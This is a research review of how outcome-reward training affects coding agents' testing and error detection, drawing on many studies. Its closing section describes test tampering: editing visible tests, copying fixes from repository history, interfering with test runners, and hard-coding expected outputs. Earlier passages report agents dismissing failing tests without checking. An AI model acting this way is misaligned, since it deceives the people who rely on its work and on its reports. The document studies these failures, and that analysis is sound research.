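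Together AI writes that during the run the agent learned to think through edge cases, such as unusual inputs and data types, and seemed to always look for existing tests that its change might break. Together AI calls this evidence anecdotal. In the main example, the agent fixes a bug, passes a test that reproduces it, writes a script to try other inputs that might fail, and then looks for the repository's own regression tests. The example shows that the trained agent can check thoroughly, but not how often it does so or whether Qwen3-32B did it less before training.

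Training updates excluded any rollout that ran out of time, steps or context, so the agent earned credit only when it deliberately submitted its work. Together AI suggests that this also encourages rigorous testing, because the agent needs to be confident before it submits. A comparison on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, showed that excluding these rollouts could prevent or delay a collapse in reward during training. The comparison didn't measure testing, so the proposed link remains a guess.

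Composer is a coding model from the company that makes the Cursor code editor. Cursor's announcement, *Composer*, lists writing and running unit tests among several useful behaviours that the model learned on its own during reinforcement learning. That sentence is the only public evidence. Cursor also trained the model to choose tools efficiently, to avoid unnecessary responses, and to avoid making claims without evidence. Pressure for efficiency would tend to discourage tests, but pressure against unsupported claims might encourage them, so the habit can't be credited to outcome reward alone.

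The reward for its successor is further from a pure outcome reward. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes extra rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor tool use. The team watched for unwanted habits during training, such as leaving long reasoning in code comments, and sometimes added new rewards in response. It also subtracts a penalty for length:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) ÷ (k(1 − q))

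Here x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns in a rollout, and k and q set the shape of the curve. The penalty for a little more work is the slope of this curve, (1 + kx)^(−q), which falls as the rollout gets longer. With q at 0.5, for example, an extra command adds ten times as much penalty at the start of a rollout as it does once kx has reached 99. A test run therefore adds more penalty after a quick one-line fix than at the end of a long task. Cursor wanted the model to be quick on easy requests, but this penalty could also make it test less on them. The report doesn't include testing rates for easy and hard tasks that would show whether this happened.

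Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, looked more closely at individual rollouts, although they also don't report how many checks the agents made. At Surge AI, a company that produces training data, they trained the open model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 expert-written tasks. The reward still came only at the end, but it gave partial credit equal to the fraction of hidden checks on the requested work that the rollout passed. On repository tasks, a rollout earned zero if it broke any test of existing behaviour. They then read pairs of rollouts by the original and trained models on the same tasks.

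Both models tested often, but they chose different tests. One task required default parameter values to work in both anonymous and named functions. The original model's code handled only anonymous functions, and its tests covered only those. The trained model started with the named-function example in the task description and then tried several other forms.

The median number of steps on the DeepSWE benchmark also fell from 150 to 98 after training. Counting checks could miss this kind of improvement, or even make it look like a decline. However, Mehta and colleagues mostly read tasks that the original model had failed and the trained one had passed. That selection favours cases where the trained model tested well and leaves out tasks where better tests made no difference.

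## In which training runs did coding agents check less, and what sets those runs apart?

*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* reports three runs in which a coding agent ran about half as many tests on its second pass through the training tasks as on its first. All three trained the same small model on the same tasks under a tight turn limit. The runs in the previous section allowed much longer rollouts and left out tasks that trial attempts had never solved. None of the teams reported how often the agent tested when only one of these factors changed, so the cause of the drop is uncertain.

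### Half as many test runs in the second epoch

The team used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on 1,058 repair tasks from ten Python projects. More than half came from the data libraries pandas and numpy. Each rollout earned 1 if its submitted patch passed the task's tests and 0 otherwise. Training made two passes through the tasks, each with 23 updates of 46 tasks.

In the plain GRPO run, the agent had only a Bash shell and made eight attempts at each task. It ran tests an average of 2.87 times per rollout in the first ten updates of the first epoch and 1.58 times in the first ten updates of the second, a 45% drop. Each average covers 3,680 rollouts, so sampling noise is very unlikely to explain the difference.

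Another run gave the agent a "skill" with each task, a note of about 100 words, written by a separate teacher model, explaining when and why a certain kind of repair applies. Test runs fell 44%, from 3.16 to 1.78 per rollout. In the second epoch only 512 of the tasks came with skills, which could have changed how much the agent tested, but test runs fell by almost the same proportion in the plain run, which had no skills.

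The steepest fall, from 2.83 to 1.21 test runs per rollout (57%), came in a training run that combined skills with a harness designed to encourage checking. The harness had a tool that ran a check and returned a short diagnosis. It also had hooks, pieces of code that insert messages at set moments. One hook inserted a reminder if the agent prepared its patch without having run a check since its last edit. The harness was still changing during the first five updates, so the starting figure averages over several versions of it.

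The team trained each configuration once and evaluated each trained model three times, which measures the noise in the evaluation but not the variation between training runs. But the plain run and the run with skills alone were separate training runs, so the fall in checking is probably not an accident of one of them. These runs don't show whether it would happen with another model or other tasks.

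The agent improved after plain GRPO even though it tested less. Its score rose from 42.2% to 47.8% on SWE-bench Verified, from 19.3% to 24.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual, and from 31.8% to 33.3% on SWE-bench Pro. Either the missing tests had contributed little, or other improvements outweighed their loss.

Some of the missing tests may have been repeats, since an agent that stops running the same test three times in a row runs fewer tests without losing any information. However, a teacher model that read the transcripts to find recurring problems listed skipping tests before submitting as one of them.

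### A harness that runs the tests itself

The teacher read those transcripts as part of HarnessAdapt-RL, the method the paper introduces. During training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol looks for problems that recur across tasks, then writes new tools or hooks to address them. The trainer runs the old and new harnesses on the same 46 tasks, with four rollouts per task for each. It compares their pass rates and "trainable rates", the share of rollouts the trainer can use to update the policy. The new version replaces the old one if at least one rate rises and neither falls.

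By the second epoch the harness had seven added tools and four hooks, including the check tool and the reminders. The agent was testing less despite these additions, so the teacher changed prepare_patch, a tool the agent used before submitting. The tool had only written the agent's changes to a patch file, but the new version also looks for relevant tests and runs them.

The tool chooses which tests to run by scoring each test file in the project. A file gets three points if its name matches that of a changed file, one if its parent directory matches, and two for each changed function or class it mentions. The tool keeps the five highest-scoring files with at least two points and runs up to two of them, within a total of 25 seconds. A hook then summarises the results and suggests that the agent look into a failure, add a check or submit. The agent can ignore the suggestion, because the harness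 doesn't block submission.

The change raised the pass rate by 6.3% and the trainable rate by 7.4%, both in relative terms. Each harness produced only 184 rollouts, so if about a third of them passed, the 6.3% increase amounts to around four extra passes, or about 2 percentage points. Chance alone typically shifts such a difference by about 5 points. The team acknowledges that its acceptance rule is not a significance test. The change also introduced the tool and the hook together, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of running the tests from that of the summary.

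The trainer accepted two of the next three proposals. One reworded the reminders about the remaining budget to say that focused tests were useful, while still discouraging repeated runs of a project's full test suite. The other added a tool for undoing the edits to a single file. The third was an instruction for the agent to run a further test itself whenever the automatic search produced no evidence. The trainer rejected it after the pass rate fell by 2.3%, again a difference of only a rollout or two.

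Comparing the full method with the run whose test count fell by 57% gives a better estimate of the effect of the second-epoch changes. Both started the second epoch from the same model and harness, but that run kept the harness fixed. The full method scored 2.6 percentage points higher over the three benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 4.3). Some of that gain may come from the reworded reminders and the undo tool.

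To measure how much the trained agent depended on its harness, the team also evaluated it with Bash alone. Its scores fell from 57.6% to 52.8% on Verified, from 37.3% to 29.6% on Multilingual and from 39.7% to 35.0% on Pro. The largest drop, 7.7 points on Multilingual, is the combined effect of losing all eight tools and five hooks. With only Bash, the agent did about as well as the one trained on skills alone, differing by 0.7 points (−0.9 to 2.3). The adapted harness therefore helped mostly while it was available, and little of its benefit carried over into the policy.

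The remedy seems to work the same way for testing. The harness runs a check the agent had been skipping, and the agent gets the result just by preparing its patch. We don't know whether the agent also began to run more tests itself, because the team counted tests only in the three runs without automatic testing.

### More self-correction in one run, less in another

In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared two training runs that moved in opposite directions. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, already trained on a stronger model's transcripts. Both runs used RLOO, which compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts at the same task. With eight attempts, this gives the same advantages as GRPO apart from a constant factor.

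In two training runs, Raoof and colleagues counted the phrases in which the agent corrected itself. In the run on freelance-style tasks graded by a language model, these phrases fell by 59%, from 19.7 to 8.0 per rollout, and tool calls fell by 8%. In the run on tasks built from Python methods and their unit tests, the phrases rose by 81%, from 0.63 to 1.14 per rollout, and tool calls rose by 31%.

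The two counts are not comparable. Their starting figures describe the same model before either run, yet one is about thirty times the other, probably because Raoof and colleagues measured the first count on SWE-bench Verified and the second on FinanceAgent, a benchmark about company filings. The percentages therefore describe changes on two different kinds of work.

An agent can also write that it made a mistake without running anything, so the count of self-corrections doesn't measure checking. In one FinanceAgent task, the untrained model took 113 turns. After training with the language-model grader, it took 12 and didn't correct itself. A language-model judge preferred the shorter attempt. In cases like this, a drop in self-correction may mean that the agent had fewer mistakes to correct.

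The reward curves also differed. In the run on Python methods, average reward rose from about 0.47 to a peak of 0.51 near step 35 of 48, then fell to about 0.14. By then roughly 80% of rollouts were running out of time, which earned a reward of zero. The agent was thinking at greater length and correcting itself more often in words, but making fewer of the tool calls that could have exposed or fixed its mistakes. In the run with the language-model grader, average reward rose almost steadily from 0.54 to 0.73, and the share of rollouts that timed out stayed between 18% and 36%.

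For the first model, Raoof and colleagues evaluated a version saved before the collapse. GPT-5 compared transcripts of the same task before and after training, with 30 pairs per run. It picked the trained model in 25 pairs for the run on Python tasks and 22 for the run with the language-model grader, too small a difference to separate the runs. On 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the model trained on Python methods solved 18 that it had failed before training and failed one that it had solved. The other run raised the average FinanceAgent score from 0.173 to 0.224. Both models improved with training, whether self-correction rose or fell.

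Raoof and colleagues suggest that the Python tasks gave a middling reward that was hard to raise, which favoured working on each problem more thoroughly, and that the same pressure, taken too far, caused the collapse. This is plausible, but the runs differed in both tasks and grader, so neither can be singled out as the cause. The team repeated the Python run with small variations, and average scores on three benchmarks stayed within about 2 points of each other. But they compared only scores, so the repeats don't show whether self-correction would rise again.

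*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Rollouts became shorter over training when the reward came from a rubric, a list of written criteria, and longer when it came from a program that verified the final result. Giving up sooner doesn't fully explain the shorter rollouts, because the rubric-trained agent submitted within its first 40 turns in 27.1% of rollouts, compared with 32.7% for one of the agents trained on verified results, and its share did not grow during training. These figures measure length, so they don't show whether the shorter rollouts contained less checking. A shorter rollout can still contain broader tests, as in Mehta and colleagues' run.

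### How the runs compare

The table sets these runs beside the two from the previous section whose training conditions are closest to them.

| Run | Model | Limit per rollout | Source of reward | Task selection | Measure | Early → late, or before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, plain GRPO | Qwen3.5-9B | 60 turns, 65,536 tokens | Tests, 0 or 1 | Removed tasks solved in all four trial attempts | Test runs per rollout | 2.87 → 1.58 |
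| Same, with skills and added tools | Qwen3.5-9B | 60 turns, 65,536 tokens | Tests, 0 or 1 | Same tasks | Test runs per rollout | 2.83 → 1.21 |
| Raoof and colleagues, Python methods | 8B model | 32,768 tokens of context, 30 minutes | Unit tests | Chose whole task sources by benchmark score | Self-correction phrases per rollout | 0.63 → 1.14 |
| Raoof and colleagues, freelance-style tasks | 8B model | 32,768 tokens of context, 30 minutes | Language model | Chose whole task sources by benchmark score | Self-correction phrases per rollout | 19.7 → 8.0 |
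| Ye and colleagues | MiMo-V2.5 | 500 turns, 516,096 tokens | Hidden tests, 0 or 1 | Kept tasks with both passes and failures in trial attempts | Distinct checking commands after the last edit | 2.03 → 2.53 |
| Du and colleagues, OpenHands | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 200,000 tokens | Hidden tests, 0 or 1 | Kept tasks solved one to three times in four | Share of rollouts that ran the test suite | 85.0% → 93.6% |

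Neither the source of the reward nor the starting frequency of checking separates the runs that checked more from those that checked less. Ye and colleagues, Du and colleagues, and the GRPO run with the 45% fall all used a reward of 1 or 0 based on tests. Cai and colleagues' two models began with about three edit–test loops per rollout, close to the GRPO run's 2.87 test runs, but their counts went up.

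The effect of model size is hard to judge from so few runs. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, which is fewer than Qwen3.5-9B uses.

The different measures could account for part of the disagreement. Ye and colleagues count a repeated command once, and Du and colleagues count rollouts with at least one test. If an agent merely stopped repeating tests, the average number of test runs would fall but neither of these figures would. An agent that went from running the same test three times in most rollouts to running it once in nearly all of them would lower the average while raising the share of rollouts with a test. If tests were spread at random across rollouts, a fall in the average from 2.87 to 1.58 would raise the share of rollouts with no test from about 6% to 21%. The averages alone don't show which of these happened.

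The remaining differences are the rollout limits and the choice of tasks. The 60-turn limit is far lower than the others, and the task pool still contained problems that the model never solved. In the plain GRPO run, all eight attempts failed in half of the groups. Ye et al. and Du et al. had removed most such tasks before training, although they used other models to judge difficulty.

### What could explain the fall

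The figures for the plain run don't support the simplest explanation, that the agent became better at the tasks and needed fewer tests. Passing rollouts averaged 24,592 tokens, failing ones 34,988 and all rollouts together 32,212, so only about 27% passed. Even if every pass had come in the second epoch, that epoch's pass rate would have been only 53%. In the payoff model, checking stops being worthwhile at 87%, assuming that it rarely uses up the budget.

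A second possibility is that the agent had already seen the tasks. The policy had attempted all the second-epoch tasks in the first epoch, and an agent that remembers a fix has less reason to test it. Du and colleagues also trained on a fixed set of tasks, going through it three times, and the share of rollouts that ran the test suite still rose. Repetition alone therefore doesn't reliably reduce testing, though it could still matter in combination with something else. Comparing the starts of two epochs cannot separate the effect of familiar tasks from that of longer training. If test runs had already fallen by the end of the first epoch, before any task repeated, familiarity could not be the main cause.

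The turn limit is a stronger candidate. Rollouts in the plain run averaged 52 of the 60 turns allowed, and testing, editing and testing again takes at least three. In the payoff model, using the repair and detection rates measured for Qwen3.5-9B, one check raises the chance of passing by an estimated 12 percentage points if it has a 2% risk of using up the budget. The gain disappears if that risk reaches about 14%, which seems possible with so few turns left. By contrast, rollouts in Du and colleagues' OpenHands run grew to an average of 83 turns, which a 60-turn limit would not have allowed.

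The changes to the harness fit this explanation too. The pass rate was higher when tests ran inside a step the agent was already taking and lower when the agent was asked for one more test of its own, though both differences could be due to chance. The reminders about the remaining budget may also have reduced testing. The first appeared when the agent had 30 turns left, halfway through its allowance, and told it to narrow its investigation and save time for a focused check. But the later rewording suggests that the teacher saw a risk of the agent cutting useful tests.

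Two facts suggest that the turn limit isn't the whole explanation. The trainable rate excludes rollouts that hit a limit, so an agent that ran out of turns while testing probably lost the credit for a correct fix but wasn't penalized for failing. Rollouts in the run with skills alone averaged 48 turns, leaving about 12 unused compared with 8 in the plain run, yet the number of test runs fell by almost the same proportion in both.

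Another possible explanation is that the agent ran more tests in the rollouts that failed. Because GRPO gives every step in a rollout the same credit, the update would then make the agent less likely to run tests, even if every test in the failing rollouts reported a real error.

In the plain run, failing rollouts were 42% longer than passing ones, so they also contained 42% more tests if the agent tested at a steady rate. The difference within a group is probably smaller, because hard tasks produce both longer rollouts and more failures, and because the trainer drops rollouts that reach the limit. Longer failing rollouts also contain more of every other command, so the update would make tests rarer relative to other actions only if tests made up a larger share of the actions in failing rollouts than in passing ones. This could happen when a model detects errors but seldom repairs them, and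 Qwen3.5-9B repaired fewer than a quarter of the errors it found on command-line tasks.

The weight a trainer gives to long rollouts could strengthen or weaken this effect. Du and colleagues weighted all rollouts equally regardless of length, and testing increased in their run. Raoof and colleagues averaged over tokens, which gives long rollouts more weight, yet the agent trained on Python methods made 31% more tool calls after training. So giving long rollouts more weight is not enough by itself to make an agent act less.

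## Does outcome reward make an agent's checks better at finding errors?

Outcome reward probably doesn't make an agent's checks much better at finding errors, although none of the training runs described so far measured this. Those runs measured the number of checks, which doesn't distinguish a test that exposes a bug from one that passes on broken code. Researchers have measured how well coding agents' checks work, but only after training was finished. The measurements from before and after training come from models that solve maths problems and puzzles without tools. Outcome reward did little to improve those models' ability to tell right work from wrong, and in some cases it made them more likely to accept wrong work.

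### What happens to 100 wrong solutions

The detection and repair rates in the payoff model come from Luo and colleagues, who ran ten agents three times on each TerminalBench 2.1 task. Language-model judges located the first complete candidate in each run. The team then rebuilt and graded it, as in the Coq example, to compare the results of the agent's own checks with whether the candidate was right. About 98% of the rebuilt candidates gave a usable answer. The table shows the rates, averaged over the ten agents.

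| Rate | Definition | Average | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | Share of first candidates that the agent goes on to check | 99.53% | 98–100% |
| Detection | Share of wrong candidates in which the checks expose an error | 61.43% | 49–72% |
| Precision of error signals | Share of reported errors where the candidate really is wrong | 92.65% | 85–99% |
| Correct passes | Share of right candidates that pass the checks | 90.25% | 87–93% |
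| Reliability of a pass | Share of passing candidates that are right | 51.52% | 30–67% |
| Repair | Share of detected wrong candidates that end up right | 49.36% | 24–76% |

For every 100 wrong candidate solutions, the agent checks nearly all, and the checks expose an error in 61. The agent then reaches a correct solution in 30 of those cases and fails in the other 31. Nearly all of the remaining 39 pass their checks despite being wrong.

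At the average first-candidate accuracy of 32%, those 100 wrong candidates would come with about 47 right ones, of which 42 would pass. The agent would then see about 81 passes, only 52% of them for correct work. An error message is therefore much stronger evidence that a candidate is wrong than a pass is that it's right.

The rates cover only the first round of checks, so the agent may still fix some of the 39 later. The judges counted an error as detected if the output visibly contradicted the task, even if the agent failed to notice, so the agent may have overlooked some of the 31 unrepaired errors. A pass could also mean little, since confirming that a file exists counted as a successful check of that one property. The judges' accuracy ranged from 77% to 87% on 20 runs that people had labelled by hand.

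The agents that wrote the best first candidates detected the smallest share of their errors. The top four, whose candidates were right 41% to 49% of the time, detected 49% to 58% of the wrong ones. The other six, whose candidates were right 12% to 32% of the time, detected 63% to 72%. Stronger agents probably avoid the errors that are easiest to detect, so the errors they still make are subtler.

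This makes the rates hard to use for judging training. If an agent's first candidates improved from 32% right to 60% right while its detection and correct-pass rates stayed the same, the reliability of a pass would rise from 52% to 78% even though the checks were no better. The detection rate could also fall without the checks getting worse, if the remaining errors are harder to detect.

### Why wrong work passes

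Passing checks are also unreliable outside command-line tasks and after the first candidate. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, build software features in successive stages without telling them whether earlier stages had passed the hidden tests. The agent's last test run passed in 73.8% of stages. Hidden tests of the new behaviour passed in 52.7% of those stages, compared with 45.2% of stages where the last test run failed and 50.4% of all stages.

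The gap is so small partly because agents usually keep working when a test fails. When a stage does end on a failure, the agent has usually decided that the failure doesn't matter. In 321 of 367 such stages, it said the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it. It had confirmed this by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321.

Wang and colleagues found that how much an agent's tests covered predicted success on the hidden tests better than whether its final test passed. Among agents at the same stage of the same task, those whose checks exercised every acceptance criterion passed the hidden tests 50.4% of the time, against 38.5% for those whose checks exercised only some. Agents whose final test passed did so 52.9% of the time, against 47.9% for those whose final test failed.

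Even full coverage won't catch an error if the code and the test share a misreading of the task. *ExecCritic* (2026) therefore trains separate models to write tests and to repair code. FeatureArc has many likely examples of shared misreadings. In 239 stages, the agent started from sound code, tested every criterion and saw its last tests pass, but failed the hidden tests. Wrong logic or a misread specification accounted for 54.4% of these failures, and missed cases or partial implementations for another 24.3%.

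An agent can also copy the expected answer from its own program's output. A prompt in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) calls this the most common way for a wrong patch to survive review and tells the agent to work out the right result from the problem description first.

Tests that models write for reported bugs are often wrong. *REAgent* (2026) counted a generated test script as correct if it reproduced the bug, passed once the reference fix was applied, and broke nothing else. A model asked directly for tests met this standard 12.97% of the time, and a more elaborate method reached between 23% and 46%. The paper still reports that imperfect tests helped agents fix more bugs, which is plausible because a failing test can point to the right part of the code even when its expected value is wrong.

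### Do an agent's own tests raise its success?

The largest experiment on this found small effects that were indistinguishable from zero. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 attempts at the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Six models differed widely in how often they created test files, and these differences didn't match the differences in their success rates. GPT-5.2 wrote a test file in 2.4% of its attempts and solved 71.8% of the tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote one in 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

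To test cause and effect more directly, the team reran four models on the same tasks with changed prompts, asking two of them to write new test files and telling the other two not to.

| Model | Instruction | Tasks solved, before → after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write test files | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write test files | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write test files | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
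| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write test files | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in tasks solved was statistically significant. But the 95% interval for Kimi runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so the experiment doesn't rule out a loss that developers would care about. The models could still run the project's existing tests or try out code on the command line, so the experiment measures only the value of new test files, not of all checking.

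Results from the two models told not to write tests suggest that the test files had some value. Across both models, 713 attempts that previously had a test file no longer had one. Of these, 91 went from solved to unsolved and 59 from unsolved to solved, a net loss of 4.5 points. That is close to the 4.2-point advantage that Ye and colleagues found for rollouts with agent-written checks. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the 713 attempts include only those where the model followed the instruction, so they aren't a random sample, and each model attempted each task only once per prompt.

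Agents also ran their new test files more often on tasks they failed, 6.45 times on average compared with 4.82 on tasks they solved. GRPO would penalise testing if this pattern held among rollouts of the same task, but these averages compare different tasks. The files contained more statements that print a value than statements that check one. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, averaged about 20 prints and 5 assertions per solved task. When a test only prints, the model has to judge whether the output is right.

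Further testing after a pass seems to add little. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed about 6,000 attempts by eight open models and graded the code after intermediate steps. The code failed hidden tests in about 30% of the attempts where the agent had seen its tests pass. This share is lower than in Luo and colleagues' study, perhaps because it counts only passes from standard test runners, which often run tests the project's developers wrote.

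After its first pass, Qwen3.6-27B typically issued 18 more commands in a simple harness called mini-SWE-agent, at 42% of the cost of those attempts. In at least 80% of them it then submitted the code it already had. To find out what the extra work was worth, the team calculated what would happen if the agent stopped once its tests had passed twice on the same code:

loss in success rate = share of attempts stopped × share of those whose code would have changed later × net repair per change

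Net repair is the share of code changes after the stopping point that fix wrong code minus the share that break correct code. It was about 0.07 in mini-SWE-agent and 0.08 in SWE-agent, a more elaborate harness. The agent changed its code after the stopping point in 10% of stopped attempts in mini-SWE-agent and 40% in SWE-agent, so stopping early would have lowered its success rate by 0.3 and 2.8 points, respectively. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's later changes broke correct code more often than they fixed wrong code (net repair was −0.18), so stopping early would have raised its success rate.

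A smaller set of tests can therefore be better than a larger, more repetitive one. *SWE Atlas* (2026) grades models on writing tests, partly by deliberately breaking the code to see whether the tests fail. The better models wrote fewer tests and aimed them more precisely at the gaps.

### A shift from wrongful rejections to false passes

In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) measured the quality of models' checks before and after training with outcome reward. They used tiny transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters. The models were trained from scratch on multiplication and Sudoku, without any natural language. At each step the model proposed a move and labelled it correct or incorrect. If it labelled the move incorrect, it discarded the move and tried again.

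Yu and colleagues first trained models on correct labels to judge whether moves were right or wrong. They then applied GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. On the harder multiplication problems, the share of right moves that the 4-million-parameter model rejected fell from 23.6% to 1.8%, but the share of wrong moves it passed rose from 2.4% to 55.5%. Its accuracy still improved, from 62.2% to 77.0%.

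Their analysis suggests why training favours this trade. Let m be the chance that a proposed move is right, w the rate of wrongful rejections and f the rate of false passes. The average number of attempts for each move the model accepts is

attempts = 1 ÷ (m × (1 − w) + (1 − m) × f)

Over training, m rose from 77.6% to 89.9%. With the error rates above, the attempts per accepted move fall from 1.67 to 1.07, and the share of accepted moves that are right falls from about 99% to 94%. The model has a limited number of attempts, and each wrongful rejection uses one up. Passing nearly everything saves attempts, and it does less harm once most proposed moves are right.

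In 20 of the 25 comparisons where wrongful rejections fell by more than five percentage points, false passes rose. The 4-million-parameter model made fewer errors of both kinds on easy multiplication. On the harder problems, the largest model's wrongful rejections fell from 13.9% to 1.1%, while its false passes rose by less, from 1.4% to 9.3%, and most people would call that a better checker. Yu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly changes the type of error, which fits the smaller models best.

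The team also showed that reward can teach a model how often to check its work while the quality of the checks stays fixed. In this experiment the model could choose whether to check each move. When it did, the researchers replaced its label with one from an expert program to which they had added errors at a set rate. False passes stayed at 10%. After 25 rounds of training, the model checked 59.8% of its moves when the rate of wrongful rejections was also 10%, and none when it was 40%.

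These results apply only partly to coding agents. In the tiny models, a check is a label that the network itself produces, so a small change in its output is enough to approve more moves. A compiler error doesn't depend on how lenient the model is. But an agent still chooses which tests to write, interprets printed values and decides whether to dismiss a failure, and reward could make any of these choices more lenient. The agents in Luo and colleagues' study already passed 39% of wrong candidates while wrongly faulting only about 10% of right ones. Since they have few wrongful rejections left to eliminate, further training may push them less toward leniency.

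The drift toward approval should be stronger when a model's own verdict determines its reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a collapse in which a model that grades its own responses comes to approve nearly all of them. When hidden tests determine the reward instead, approving wrong code earns nothing.

### The same comparison in language models

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, using three language models that solve maths problems without tools. They trained each with GRPO for 1,000 steps, rewarding only right answers. Before and after training, the models judged whether solutions written by another model were correct. Using another model's solutions avoids the problem that a model's own errors become harder to spot as it improves.

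After training with outcome reward, the accuracy of these judgements rose from 45.6% to 46.0% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, fell from 59.8% to 55.2% in the 3-billion model and rose from 64.5% to 68.8% in the 7-billion model. Rewarding correct judgements instead raised accuracy in all three models, to 62.3%, 65.7% and 69.5%. The gap between the two kinds of training was 16.3 percentage points in the smallest model and 0.7 in the largest. With three models and one run of each kind, it is unclear whether outcome reward improves judgement in larger models or whether the 7-billion model's gain is noise.

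Two further tests suggest little improvement. The team planted mistakes in partly written solutions and asked models to continue, and outcome-trained models recovered only slightly more often than untrained ones. When the outcome-trained 1.5-billion-parameter model used its own judgements to choose among several of its answers, its accuracy was between 2.2 points lower and 0.2 points higher than with a simple majority vote.

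### Demonstrating how to check

Demonstrations might teach a model to find errors if outcome reward doesn't do so reliably. Luo and colleagues tried this with a method they call student-conditioned verification distillation. The model in training, the "student", works on a task until it has a complete candidate solution. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, then takes over in the same environment with the same history and a temporary instruction to check the candidate, fix any defect and check again. The team keeps the attempts that pass the official grader, removes the temporary instruction, and trains the student to imitate only what GLM-5.2 wrote.

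Because of the handover, the student learns to check for the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. In ordinary distillation, the stronger model does the whole task, so the student learns from checks on work it wouldn't have written. For each student, Luo and colleagues compared the two methods on the same 7,400 to 7,600 tasks.

| Student model | Benchmark | Untrained | Imitates whole solutions | Imitates checks and repairs of its own candidates |
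|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | TerminalBench 2.1 | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | TerminalBench 2.1 | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | TerminalBench 2.1 | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | SWE-bench Verified | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

The method raised pass rates on TerminalBench by 9.74 to 16.85 points. It also largely avoided the losses that ordinary distillation caused on SWE-bench Verified, which no training task closely resembled. To test whether the handover itself mattered, the team retrained Qwen3.5-9B with candidates from different models. It scored 33.3% after training on its own candidates and 29.2% after training on GLM-5.2's, though repeated evaluations varied by a point or two.

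On average, 5.5 points of the improvement came from better first candidates and 7.2 from what the students did afterwards. The share of wrong candidates they corrected, after subtracting the right candidates they broke, rose from about 24% before training to about 35% after it. On tasks that the untrained model and both trained versions could solve, the students used 1.5% to 17% fewer terminal commands after training but wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text.

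Better recovery could come from finding more errors or from fixing more of those found. Luo and colleagues didn't report detection and repair rates for the trained students, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations. The students also learned by imitation, with the grader used only to select examples, so the study provides a contrast to outcome reward but doesn't test it.

### The missing measurement

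For coding agents, the closest result comes from a comparison in which rewarding only correct solutions raised the precision of the agents' tests slightly, from 26.8% to 28.5%. Precision doesn't measure how many errors the tests miss or how many the agent repairs. A team could measure both by applying Luo and colleagues' diagnosis to an agent before and after training with outcome reward.

The two versions of the agent would have to start from the same saved candidates, some right and some wrong. Otherwise the trained agent would face its own errors, which are probably subtler, and it could detect a smaller share of them even if its checks were no worse. Luo and colleagues have already shown that one model can take over another's half-finished environment, so the experiment needs no new technique. If the trained agent runs more checks on these candidates but detects no more of the errors,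 outcome reward has made it check more often but not more effectively.

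## When does training reward an agent for tampering with tests?

An agent whose work fails a test can change the test instead of fixing the work. Outcome reward encourages this when rollouts with tampering pass the grader more often than honest attempts at the same task. This can happen only if the agent can change something the grader depends on, such as a test file, or find an answer the grader will accept, such as a copy of the original fix.

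### Visible and hidden tests

Suppose a repository contains a test that fails because of a bug. The agent can make the test pass by fixing the bug or by editing the test. If the grader runs the test file as the agent left it, either change earns a reward of 1. If the grader uses its own hidden tests, as in Ye and colleagues' run, editing the visible test doesn't affect the reward.

Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, two edit the test and leave the bug in place, and two others fix the bug. If the grader uses the edited test, all four pass, and the two that tampered have a combined advantage of +2. If the grader restores the original test, only the two that fixed the bug pass, and the two that tampered have a combined advantage of about −1.2.

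The penalty for tampering disappears if no rollout fixes the bug, because all eight rollouts score 0 when the original test is restored. If the test is editable and one rollout tampers while the other seven fail, the tampering rollout gets an advantage of about +2.6, the largest possible in a group of eight. An editable test therefore reinforces only tampering on tasks the policy can't solve.

Some of these tasks are unsolvable because they are faulty. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) found that unclear instructions and mismatched tests were much more common among the tasks its model never solved. Some tests expected a typo from the original code. An honest agent can almost never pass such a test, so nearly all the reward on that task goes to shortcuts.

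Restoring the tests also leaves the agent other ways to pass without solving the task. The grader has to run the agent's code, and if that code runs inside the testing program, it may be able to interfere with how the program reports results. The agent may find a copy of the fix in the repository's history or on the web. If it has seen the grader's tests or can guess them, it can also write code that recognises particular test inputs and returns the expected outputs.

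### Training with a leaky grader

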